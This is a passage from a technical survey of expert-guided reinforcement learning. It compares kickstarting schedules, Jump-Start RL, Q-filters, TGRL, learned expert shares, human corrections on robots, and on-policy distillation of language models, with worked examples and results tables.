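| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
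| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted during training | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After 1 billion frames, the kickstarted students are within about two points of each other, so early results do not reveal a bad schedule. By the end, the student with a constant weight scores close to its teacher, and students trained with the two slowest fades from a weight of 2 score slightly worse than one trained without a teacher. In the last row, a population of agents trains in parallel, and weaker members copy the networks and settings of stronger ones, with small random changes. This removes the need to guess a schedule but requires several training runs at once.

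The same search can separate good teachers from bad ones. One teacher trained only on a laser-tag game with a single opponent, where rewards were so rare that it learned nothing. Another had learned a version with three opponents. The weight on the first teacher quickly fell to zero, and the student mastered both games by carrying over what it had learned from the second teacher.

### Letting the expert open each episode

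In Jump-Start RL, the expert, or guide, acts for the first $h$ steps of an episode and the learner finishes it. At first, $h$ equals the length of the episode. It shrinks whenever the combined policy's performance reaches a threshold, so the learner takes over further from the goal. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this method as replacing the task's starting states with easier ones.

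Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row between two buttons. Random attempts succeed about once in a million. If a guide makes the first 19 choices, the learner has an even chance of finding the last one. Once the learner knows the last choice, the guide can make only the first 18, which again leaves one new choice to find. Uchendu and colleagues prove that for tasks of this kind, a guide can reduce the experience needed from exponential in the horizon to polynomial. The guide has to visit the states that the best policy visits, though it may choose poor actions there.

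Jump-Start RL helped most when there were few demonstrations. Uchendu and colleagues tested it on a simulated task of picking a named object from a table, using a guide trained by behavior cloning. With 20 demonstrations, Jump-Start RL succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best competing method and 5 percent for cloning alone. With 20,000 demonstrations, Jump-Start RL and the best competing method both succeeded 55 percent of the time, and cloning alone 48 percent. Adding a jump start can also hurt performance. On a door-opening task with the full dataset, it lowered another algorithm's score from 50.2 to 28.5.

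Choosing $h$ at random in each episode gave similar final results on the picking task (53 percent with 20 demonstrations), although learning was slower at first. Reaching useful states therefore seems to matter more than the order in which the learner sees them. A guide that stands still doesn't help the learner reach those states, so the learner can't reach them until its own part of the episode is long enough.

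### Comparing the expert with the learner

A schedule can't take account of an expert that is good at one part of a task and bad at another. The Q-filter decides for each demonstrated action separately. It applies the imitation loss only if the critic gives the demonstrated action $a$ a higher value than the learner's own choice:

$$Q(s,a)>Q(s,\pi(s))$$

The filter comes from *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), which also shows why an imitation loss can be necessary. With demonstrations in its training data but no imitation loss, a simulated robot learned to add just one block when the task was to stack four. Adding another could knock over the blocks already in place and lose the reward for them, so stopping was safer. Learning to stack three blocks took about twice as long without the imitation loss.

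The Q-filter depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic scores the demonstrated action at 0.70 and the learner's at 0.72, a small error can reverse the decision, and the imitation loss switches on and off as the critic changes. *SCAPE* (2021) reports that this can make the updates oscillate and prevent the policy from settling. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) adds a tolerance, so imitation stops only when the learner's action scores clearly higher. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the learner in this example would still imitate the demonstrated action.

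Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, ask whether the teacher is helping at all. They train a main policy on reward and imitation together, and an auxiliary policy on reward alone. The main policy's weight on imitation is $\alpha/(1+\eta)$, where $\alpha$ is the largest weight allowed and $\eta\ge 0$ changes with the difference in return:

$$\eta\;\leftarrow\;\eta-\mu\,\big[J(\pi_{\text{main}})-J(\pi_{\text{reward only}})\big]$$

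Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=1$, so the weight on imitation is 0.5, and the step size is $\mu=0.05$. If the main policy earns 10 more than the auxiliary one, $\eta$ falls to 0.5 and the weight rises to 0.67. If it earns 10 less, $\eta$ rises to 1.5 and the weight falls to 0.4.

The hardest test of TGRL was turning a pen in a simulated robot hand that had only touch and joint sensors. The teacher could see the pen and succeeded 78 percent of the time. Students succeeded 47 percent of the time when trained on reward alone, 54 percent with imitation and 73 percent with TGRL. In a maze like the two-door task, where a button reveals the hidden goal, TGRL trained a student that always succeeded, even with a teacher that succeeded only 40 percent of the time. ADVISOR, which stops imitating where the student cannot reproduce the teacher's actions, did no better than imitation in the maze, because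 the student could copy the teacher until the path forked, after it had already passed the button.

TGRL trains two policies and collects half of its new data with each. If the auxiliary policy learns nothing, almost any main policy beats it, so comparing the two is uninformative. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this problem by letting both policies learn from the same pool of data. Where training on reward alone never succeeded, a student whose teacher had a 40 percent success rate reached 65 percent.

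With several experts, the best one to follow can change from state to state. MAMBA, from *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020), takes the highest value that any expert would achieve from each state and trains the learner to improve on it. With a single expert, this is close to AggreVaTe. MAMBA estimates these values by running experts chosen at random. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues found this wasteful in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023). Their method instead runs the expert that could plausibly be the best in the current state, given the uncertainty in its estimated value.

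But if all the experts are bad in some state, MAMBA still learns from the least bad one. RPI, from Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, adds the learner to the comparison:

$$f(s)=\max\{V^{1}(s),\dots,V^{K}(s),V^{\pi}(s)\}$$

Suppose that from some state, one expert would earn 40, another 55, and the learner 50. An action there counts as good only if it leads to more than 55. Once the learner can earn 60, the threshold becomes 60, and training in that state is ordinary reinforcement learning. RPI estimates each value with five networks and ignores an expert's estimate if the networks disagree too much. With three experts per task, RPI had the best results in all eight control tasks tested. On one task, it scored 645 with all three experts and less than 600 with any single expert.

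*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) applies a similar choice between expert and learner to recordings that contain the expert's states but not its actions.

### Learning the expert's share

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) represents the expert's influence as a single number, $\lambda$, and trains it along with the policy. The method divides each episode into blocks of $k$ steps. At the start of each block, the expert takes control with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise the learner does. The learner trains on reward in the blocks it controls and trains to predict the expert's actions in the rest.

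The draw ignores the state, so both kinds of block start from the same mix of states, and comparing their results is fair. Let $A(s,\text{expert})$ be the advantage of giving the expert the block that starts in state $s$, and $A(s,\text{learner})$ the same for the learner. If block $j$ starts in state $s_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\lambda}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j}\gamma^{jk}\big(A(s_j,\text{expert})-A(s_j,\text{learner})\big)\Big]$$

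$\lambda$ rises while the expert's blocks earn more reward than the learner's, and falls once the learner's blocks earn more. The learner's critic estimates the advantages from the same rollouts, so the method needs no separate test runs. The expert can be any program that returns an action.

This alone would not always remove the expert, because when the expert and learner are equally good, the difference is zero and $\lambda$ does not change. Affinita and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, $c\,\sigma$, from the gradient, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the block advantages and $c=0.3$. In an episode with a single block and $\sigma=5$, the penalty is 1.5, so the expert's share grows if it is ahead by 3 but shrinks if it is ahead by only 1.

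Blocks are necessary because a single step is weak evidence of whether the expert or the learner is better. After one step by the expert, another random draw decides who acts next, and the outcome depends mostly on the actions that follow. Affinita and colleagues measured the average difference between expert and learner relative to the noise. It was close to zero or negative for single steps and grew with block length. But longer blocks leave fewer comparisons in the same amount of data. Blocks of 100 steps give a hundredth as many as single steps, so the difference relative to the noise has to be at least ten times larger to compensate. The best length was between about 75 and 300 steps. They used 100 for continuous control and 30 for gridworlds.

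They compared the method with seven alternatives on 25 continuous control tasks and nine gridworlds with rare rewards. The experts reached about 60 percent of the best return on the control tasks and about 70 percent of the maximum in the gridworlds. Each method had 20 million steps and five random seeds per task. The second column shows how many steps a method typically took to reach 75 percent of the best final result on a task. The last two columns show its average final return as a percentage of the best method's.

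| Method | Median steps, all tasks | Return, all tasks | Return, gridworlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned share | 5.1 million | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| Jump-Start RL | 5.8 million | 88.9% | 83.5% |
| Behavior cloning, then PPO | 6.0 million | 83.4% | 64.9% |
| Share fading over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 million | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Share fading over 1 million steps | 7.0 million | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| Share fading over 5 million steps | 8.7 million | 86.0% | 90.7% |
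| Kickstarting | 10.1 million | 78.9% | 77.5% |
| PPO alone | 11.9 million | 66.5% | 33.6% |

Other methods beat the learned share on some tasks. On a walking humanoid, Jump-Start RL reached a return of 950, compared with 768 for the learned share. In a gridworld with lava, where the expert was very poor, the share that faded over 2.5 million steps did best. Affinita and colleagues also had to adapt Jump-Start RL, which was designed for a different kind of reinforcement learning, and ran kickstarting with a population of only four. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against fixed schedules, which differed from the learned share in little else, than against these two methods. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, all three fixed schedules ended with a return of about 35, compared with 936 for PPO without an expert and 993 for the learned share.

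One experiment tested whether $\lambda$ responds to the expert's quality. The task was to swing up a pole on a cart, and the expert was a planner whose model was given increasingly inaccurate masses for the cart and pole. The worse the model, the sooner $\lambda$ reached zero, from 9.8 million steps with an exact model to 2.2 million with the worst, which understated the masses by 90 percent. The learner's final return was about the same for every model except the worst, and even with that one it beat PPO.

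Without the penalty, $\lambda$ never reached zero on 13 of the 25 control tasks, which limited the learner to the expert's level. With a penalty ten times the usual size, training dropped the expert after 0.6 million steps on average, too early for the expert to help much. The imitation loss also needed a moderate weight. Without this loss, the learner made almost no progress on the humanoid tasks, and with ten times the usual weight, it stayed near the expert's level on a task that involved spinning an object with a finger.

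In the last test, a simulated point mass had to cross a frozen lake where a third of the cells in a 36 by 36 grid were holes, and it earned a reward only for reaching the goal. At each step, there was a 30 percent chance that the ice turned the commanded push by 90 degrees. The expert always fell in because it followed the shortest path, which passes close to the holes, and made no allowance for slipping. The learner kept to the expert's route but stayed clear of the holes, and it reached the goal in 98.5 percent of episodes. Jump-Start RL reached it in 27.6 percent and kickstarting in 3.7 percent. PPO never reached it, with or without behavior cloning first. This was only one map, but it shows that an expert's success rate can be a poor measure of its usefulness to a learner.

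The rule may fail if the learner can never catch up with the expert, for example because the expert has extra information. In the two-door task, the expert earns 1 and the best learner earns 0.9, because the learner has to look first. If each episode is one block and nothing else varies, $\sigma$ is at most 0.05 and the price at most 0.015. The expert's lead of 0.1 always exceeds that price, so the expert's share would stay at the maximum, and the imitation loss would keep training the learner to pick a door without looking. A trainer with such an expert would have to set an end date for imitation or use a comparison like TGRL's.

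### When a person takes over from a robot

On a physical robot, a person often decides who is in control. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner drives until the person watching judges that it is getting into trouble. The person then takes over completely and hands back control once the situation is safe. The method adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the training data. In a test on a real car that had to steer around obstacles, the policy trained this way had no collisions and never left the road, while the policies from behavior cloning and DAgger each collided and left the road.

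HG-DAgger copies corrections and uses no reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added reward in HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A person first gives a small number of demonstrations, and a classifier learns to recognize success from camera images. The robot then practices, and the person steps in when it gets stuck. These corrections are stored with the demonstrations, and each update draws half of its data from that set and half from the robot's practice. The robot learned tasks such as inserting a memory module and fitting a timing belt, and by the end of training it succeeded almost every time. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of practice, and the timing belt took about six. A robot trained by imitation on a comparable amount of human data succeeded about half the time on average and took 1.8 times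 as long to complete the tasks.

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence combined corrections and practice at a larger scale, using a value function to judge the robot's own actions. On their hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the robot learned without corrections to fold a T-shirt so that the collar always faced up, reaching a 97 percent success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts each.

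The fraction of time a person spends in control resembles $\lambda$. A falling fraction suggests that the robot is improving, but the fraction also depends on how patient the person is. People step in where the robot is doing badly, so comparing returns from their stretches of control with returns from the robot's does not show who is better. The comparison does show this when control is assigned in random blocks, as in Affinita and colleagues' work. Episodes with a correction also can't count as the robot's successes, so its own success rate has to be measured in episodes where nobody intervenes, even when someone would like to.

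### Signs of a wrong handover

If the expert guides training for too long, the learner's performance levels off near the expert's. For example, when Schmitt and colleagues kept the weight on the teacher constant, the learner finished at 41.2, close to the teacher's 39.7. A plateau there could also mean that the task allows nothing better, or that the learner is too small. To find out, a trainer can copy the learner and its critic at that point, then continue training one copy with the expert and one without. If only the copy without the expert improves, the expert was limiting the learner.

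If the expert leaves too early, performance falls when the learner has to act alone. In Affinita and colleagues' gridworlds, behavior cloning followed by PPO learned fastest on five of the nine tasks but ended with no reward on the two largest mazes of one type. The trainer may not see the fall coming if they only measure the expert and learner together. A learner that always fails in the second half of a task looks competent as long as the expert takes over there. Regularly testing the learner alone, from the task's ordinary starting states, reveals this before the expert leaves.

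Shenfeld and colleagues point out that when a learner's best strategy is very different from the teacher's, its performance may have to drop before it improves. If performance does not recover, the critic is worth checking first, because Uchendu and colleagues saw an untrained critic ruin a working policy. The trainer can return to the last good policy, hold it fixed while the critic trains on its rollouts, and then let reinforcement learning change the policy again. If performance still falls, the learner probably needs more of the expert's help in the states where it fails.

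## Language models: copying a teacher, being graded by it, or learning from reward

A developer with access to a strong language model can train a smaller one by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the strong model's answers, by on-policy distillation, or by reinforcement learning with a verifier. In SFT, the strong model provides both the states the smaller model trains on and the judgment of what to do in them. In on-policy distillation, it provides only the judgment, and reinforcement learning doesn't use it.

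On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, except that the teacher usually scores the student's token instead of providing a better one. Scoring takes little compute, but it also causes some of the method's failures.

### One round of on-policy distillation

The method reached language models in 2023, in two papers that Song and Zheng treat as its starting points. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the trainer choose what share of the training text the student writes and how to measure the student's distance from the teacher. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimizes the distance over whole answers, so it also penalizes an early token for disagreements that come later. MiniLLM needed some text sampled with the teacher's help and a correction for length. Without them, the measured distance could keep falling while the student learned to write repetitive, short or meaningless answers.

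The version that Thinking Machines describes is simpler:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the trainer records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads each answer in a single pass and returns the probability it would have given to each of those tokens.
3. For each token, the trainer subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. The token's advantage is minus this difference.
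4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Averaged over the tokens the student might write in state $s$, the difference in step 3 is the reverse KL divergence between student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_T$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\log\pi_T(a\mid s)\big]$$

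It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

Suppose the student answers 2 + 3 × 4 with "2 + 3 = 5, and 5 × 4 = 20". It opens with "2" with probability 0.6, but the teacher, which would multiply first, gives that opening a probability of 0.02. The penalty is ln(0.6/0.02), or about 3.4. After "5 × 4 =", the student gives "20" a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, so the penalty is about 0.01. The final answer is wrong, but it follows from the earlier steps, so almost all of the penalty falls on the opening.

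Thinking Machines found this pattern in a real example. A question asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher's largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases, and the wrong final answer got no penalty. These per-token penalties are more informative than a verifier's single grade, but they depend on the teacher giving low probability to the token where an error starts. If the teacher had also given "2" a high probability as the opening token, no penalty on a later token would have corrected the mistake, whereas a verifier would still have rejected 20.

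In this version, each token's update depends only on its own score. Thinking Machines tried including the scores of later tokens, as MiniLLM does, and saw no benefit. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring later scores biases the update, but makes its worst-case variance grow with the square of the answer's length instead of the fourth power. Going from 100 tokens to 1,000 therefore raises the bound on this variance 100-fold rather than 10,000-fold.

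### Forward and reverse KL

SFT also minimizes a KL divergence, but with the models swapped. It minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the teacher's outputs and is large when the student gives some of them little probability. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs and is large when the teacher gives some of them little probability. The choice between the two matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly, because an exact match would bring both to zero.

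Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem with algebra half the time and with a diagram half the time, and almost never muddles the two. A small student cannot represent this distribution, and the closest it can get is one of two policies:

| | Algebra | Diagram | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Broad student | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
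| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favors the broad student, which covers both of the teacher's methods but muddles them 40 percent of the time. Reverse KL favors the narrow student, which has nearly lost the diagram method but almost always does something the teacher would do. The narrow student is better when the model gets one attempt per question. If the model will go on to reinforcement learning, losing the diagram method may matter, because training on rollouts can't reinforce a method the student no longer tries.

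Zhao and colleagues measured both effects by training a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics with teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points. Student-written text raised it by 1.8 points overall, and by 3.55 when training used answers of up to 4,096 tokens. But with long answers, reverse KL drove the student's randomness close to zero, and its answers grew until they hit the length limit. With the smaller teacher and student-written text, answers on the MATH-500 benchmark averaged 8,189 tokens under reverse KL, against a limit of 8,192, and 2,031 under forward KL.

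The ranking then reversed under reinforcement learning. After training on long student-written answers, the reverse-KL student started at about 45 percent on MATH-500 and fell to about 36, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40 to 45. A trainer who plans a reward stage shouldn't pick the distillation method by its score before that stage. Zhao and colleagues found that a mixture weighted toward forward KL kept most of the accuracy and kept answers from growing uncontrollably long. Another remedy was to start with short answers and lengthen them only while the student's randomness stayed above a threshold. With the smaller teacher, this raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.0 percent.

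### What it costs compared with reinforcement learning

The comparison that made the method popular comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teachers' answers and continued training it in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions. AIME is an American mathematics exam with 30 problems a year, and LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark.

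| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every benchmark reported and used a tenth of the GPU hours. The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent with distillation and stayed at 90.0 with reinforcement learning. This evidence is thin, since 3.3 points is one problem out of 30, and the difference on the 2025 exam is also one problem.

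Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with its own accounting. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 60 percent on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then took it to 70 percent in about 150 updates. Continuing with SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts in total, if the trend had held. The table gives the extra computation for each route, in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations:

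| From 60 to 70 percent | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If the teacher's answers are already published, the extra SFT takes only the student's 15 units of compute, about 9 times as much as distillation's 1.66. If the teacher still has to generate them, the total is 49 units, about 30 times as much as distillation. Thinking Machines estimates that Qwen's reinforcement learning run used about as much compute as the student's share of the extra SFT. Distillation saves compute only on the last ten points, though. The first round of SFT took 12.3 units, more than seven times as much as the distillation that followed.

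Both comparisons also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Qwen's large models went through reinforcement learning themselves before becoming teachers. Song and Zheng describe a study that included this compute, in which several specialist teachers trained one student. Distillation alone took less than a fifth as much compute as separate reinforcement learning in each domain, but with the specialists' training included, the total was 1.14 to 1.19 times that of separate reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation saves compute when the teacher already exists or when many students will share it.

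Another experiment by Thinking Machines suggests why copying a strategy takes so much less computation than discovering it. The company trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates and with 50 to 100 times less computation. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to try strategies, most of which it drops, while distillation transfers only the final one. This was a favorable case for distillation because the teacher and student started from the same base model.

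### Text the teacher would never write

The method assumes that the teacher's scores are good in the student's states. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested this on student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens. They cut each solution at several points and had the teacher finish it. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Solutions this long probably include many that had already gone badly wrong, so the decline may be smaller in ordinary text. But *O²PD* (2026) also found a decline on MATH-500, where a teacher that solved 85.8 percent of problems alone did worse the more of the student's text it had to continue.

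The damage comes mostly from failed attempts. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's accuracy drops markedly with length on attempts heading for a wrong answer. Its method therefore trains on all of a successful attempt but only on the opening of a failed one. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains that after an error, the teacher's probabilities split between carrying on with the faulty argument and turning back. Suppose that after "2 + 3 = 5, and", the teacher gives 0.6 to carrying on and the student gives it 0.9. The penalty for carrying on is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.4, compared with 3.4 for the opening token, so the student gets only a weak signal to turn back.

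Sometimes the teacher's grading provides no signal at all. Fu and colleagues show a student repeating the same text in a loop. Once a passage has repeated a few times, the teacher also predicts another repetition, so the two models agree and the penalty vanishes. A low reverse KL therefore doesn't guarantee useful text. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behavior to which the teacher assigns high probability, but repeated text can be probable token by token and still be useless.

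For the same reason, a falling KL doesn't prove that training is working. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a capable student only on problems it was failing, without SFT first. Both the KL and accuracy on held-out problems fell during training, so anyone using this method has to measure accuracy separately.

Shorter answers avoid part of the problem. Li and colleagues tried six length limits with one student and teacher. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while 500 and 1,000 gave too little to learn from. At 10,000 and 15,000, training collapsed late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the ends of its answers, then progressively earlier. Another remedy is to train the teacher on students' partial solutions before it teaches, as in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* and *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026).

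### A teacher with different habits

A higher test score does not make a model a better teacher. Li and colleagues tested two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was a copy of the student that had been improved by reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the copy. With the copy as its teacher, the student closed more than 80 percent of the gap between them, but it learned nothing from the larger model.

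They then swapped the roles and made the improved copy the student. With the original 1.5-billion model as teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level with the 7-billion model as teacher, even though that model scored higher than the student. Li and colleagues conclude that the two original models, which were trained on the same data, reason the same way, and that on-policy distillation copies the teacher's way of reasoning whether or not it is better than the student's. A teacher is therefore most useful if it has learned something the student has never trained on.

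When Li and colleagues averaged the 7-billion-parameter teacher's scores over each answer, a correct answer outscored an incorrect one 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the teacher that worked. They suspect that the larger model's token scores push the update in different directions and cancel out, but they did not test this. A trainer who checked only whether the teacher scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones would have missed the problem.

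The overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens, measured on the student's own text, is a more useful early sign. In Li and colleagues' successful runs, this overlap rose from about 72 to 91 percent, while in the failed run it stagnated from the start. In another pair of runs, two 4-billion-parameter teachers had similar scores, and the one with more initial overlap produced the better student. The other student eventually caught up in overlap but not in accuracy.

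Some apparent disagreement between student and teacher comes from differences in how they divide text into tokens. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the student writes the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, but the teacher splits it differently and so penalizes a correct marker. Their student averaged 28.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks before training and 36.4 percent after ordinary on-policy distillation. Leaving the problem markers out of the scoring raised this to 40.7 percent. Keeping them in, but comparing the two models over the teacher's several likeliest tokens instead of only the token written, gave 41.7 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary distillation can therefore come from fixing the markers. Li and colleagues likewise found that scoring only the student's token did about as well as comparing many.

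### Tokens the student never writes

A teacher that scores only the student's own tokens gives almost no help to a token the student hardly ever writes. Comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary fixes this with forward KL but not with reverse KL. Write $z_a$ for the score that the student's network gives token $a$ before converting scores to probabilities. The slopes of the two divergences are

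$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta)}{\partial z_a}=\pi_\theta(a)-\pi_T(a),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)}{\partial z_a}=\pi_\theta(a)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)\Big]$$

The reverse KL's slope contains the student's probability as a factor. Suppose there are two tokens, the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, and the student gives one of them 0.00001. The slope on that token's score is about 0.5 under the forward KL and about 0.0001 under the reverse KL, which is more than 4,000 times smaller.

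This is why a stage of SFT usually comes first. Thinking Machines describes SFT as adding new tokens to the student's repertoire, after which training with reverse KL can select among them. Qwen trained its smaller models in this order, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also read images. SFT also brings the student's habits closer to the teacher's. Li and colleagues first trained a student on 200,000 answers from a poorly matched teacher. Distillation was then more stable and reached a higher accuracy than it did without SFT. The comparison does not show that SFT was the best use of compute, because the student that received it had much more training in total.

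### Grading by the same model with a demonstration

Without a stronger model, a trainer can build a teacher from the student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, do this with expert demonstrations. Their method, SDFT, works as follows:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. A second copy of the model sees the question, an expert's answer to it, and an instruction to respond in its own way. This copy is the teacher.
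3. The teacher gives its probabilities for every token of the student's answer, and the student trains to match them.
4. The teacher's parameters follow a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly as the student learns.

The method assumes that the model can make good use of a demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this on a task in which a 7-billion-parameter model must choose the right call to a software tool. The model succeeded 42 percent of the time without a demonstration and every time with one, and all 50 reasoning traces they read by hand were valid. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than the SFT-trained model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26, so the student had less to change. Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method from reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice, which fits Zhao and colleagues'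 warnings about reverse KL.

The model was trained on questions about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, to test whether the method can teach facts. Indirect questions, such as which countries required humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the new facts without naming them.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
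| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The difference was larger when a model trained to reason at length learned from demonstrations that contained only answers. On medical questions, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent and shortened its responses by almost a third. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7 percent and kept responses nearly as long as before. SFT taught the model to copy the demonstrations' brevity, while the teacher in SDFT still reasoned in the model's own way.

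Both the teacher and the student's own states matter here. On the tool task, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on text the same teacher wrote. These students did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with SDFT.

SDFT beat SFT only with larger models. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, but a 7-billion one did 4 points better and a 14-billion one 7 points better. Smaller models make poor use of a demonstration, so they make poor teachers. SDFT also did poorly at turning a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", even though they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed this.

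That last flaw is a mild form of the imitation gap that arises with any teacher that sees the answer, which *VISTA* (2026) illustrates with examples from mathematics. Knowing the answer is therefore poor evidence that a teacher judges attempts well. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) test this judgment better in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*. They fix a set of the student's right and wrong attempts, change only what the teacher sees, and check whether its scores rank the right attempts higher. The teacher ranked them best when it saw two of the student's other successful attempts and one failed attempt. The method needs a verifier to sort the attempts, so it suits tasks where reinforcement learning is also possible.

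### Choosing by access, cost and ceiling

| Method | What it needs | Running cost | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | The teacher's text | The teacher writes each answer once, and others can reuse it | The teacher's ability, and errors in states its answers never reach |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens | The student writes and the teacher scores new text in every round | Usually the teacher's ability |
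| Self-distillation | Demonstrations, and a model that can use them in its prompt | About 2.5 times the computation of SFT and 4 times the training time | What the model can do with a demonstration |
| Reinforcement learning | A verifier | Many attempts for each piece of feedback | What the student finds by trying |

The choice often depends on access to the teacher. A teacher that returns only text can't score the student's tokens, so SFT is the simplest option. Song and Zheng list alternatives that still use the student's own text, such as training a classifier to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and using its output as a reward.

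When both kinds of distillation are possible, the computation required depends on how often the trainer will reuse the data. Zhao and colleagues stored the teacher's text and probabilities and trained on them repeatedly. With short answers, this reached 38 to 40 percent on MATH-500 with much less computation than training on new student text. On-policy distillation gave better results for the same number of updates, so it makes more sense once further training on stored text yields little improvement.

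The ceiling matters most to a developer whose own model is already among the strongest. Qwen's distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.4 percent on AIME 2024, while its two teachers scored 81.4 and 85.7. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to pass this limit by measuring how the teacher differs from an earlier or weaker model and pushing the student further in that direction. According to Song and Zheng, this can help in mathematics and programming, but pushing too far makes answers longer and less accurate. The direction still depends on what the teacher has already learned, whereas a verifier can reward a correct solution that the teacher would have given a low probability.

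## Language models: when to add expert solutions to reward training

Reward training can only reinforce correct solutions that the model has written. If every attempt at a problem fails, an expert's solution can provide a correct one. The trainer then has to decide which problems need an expert solution and how much of it to show the model.

### When every attempt fails

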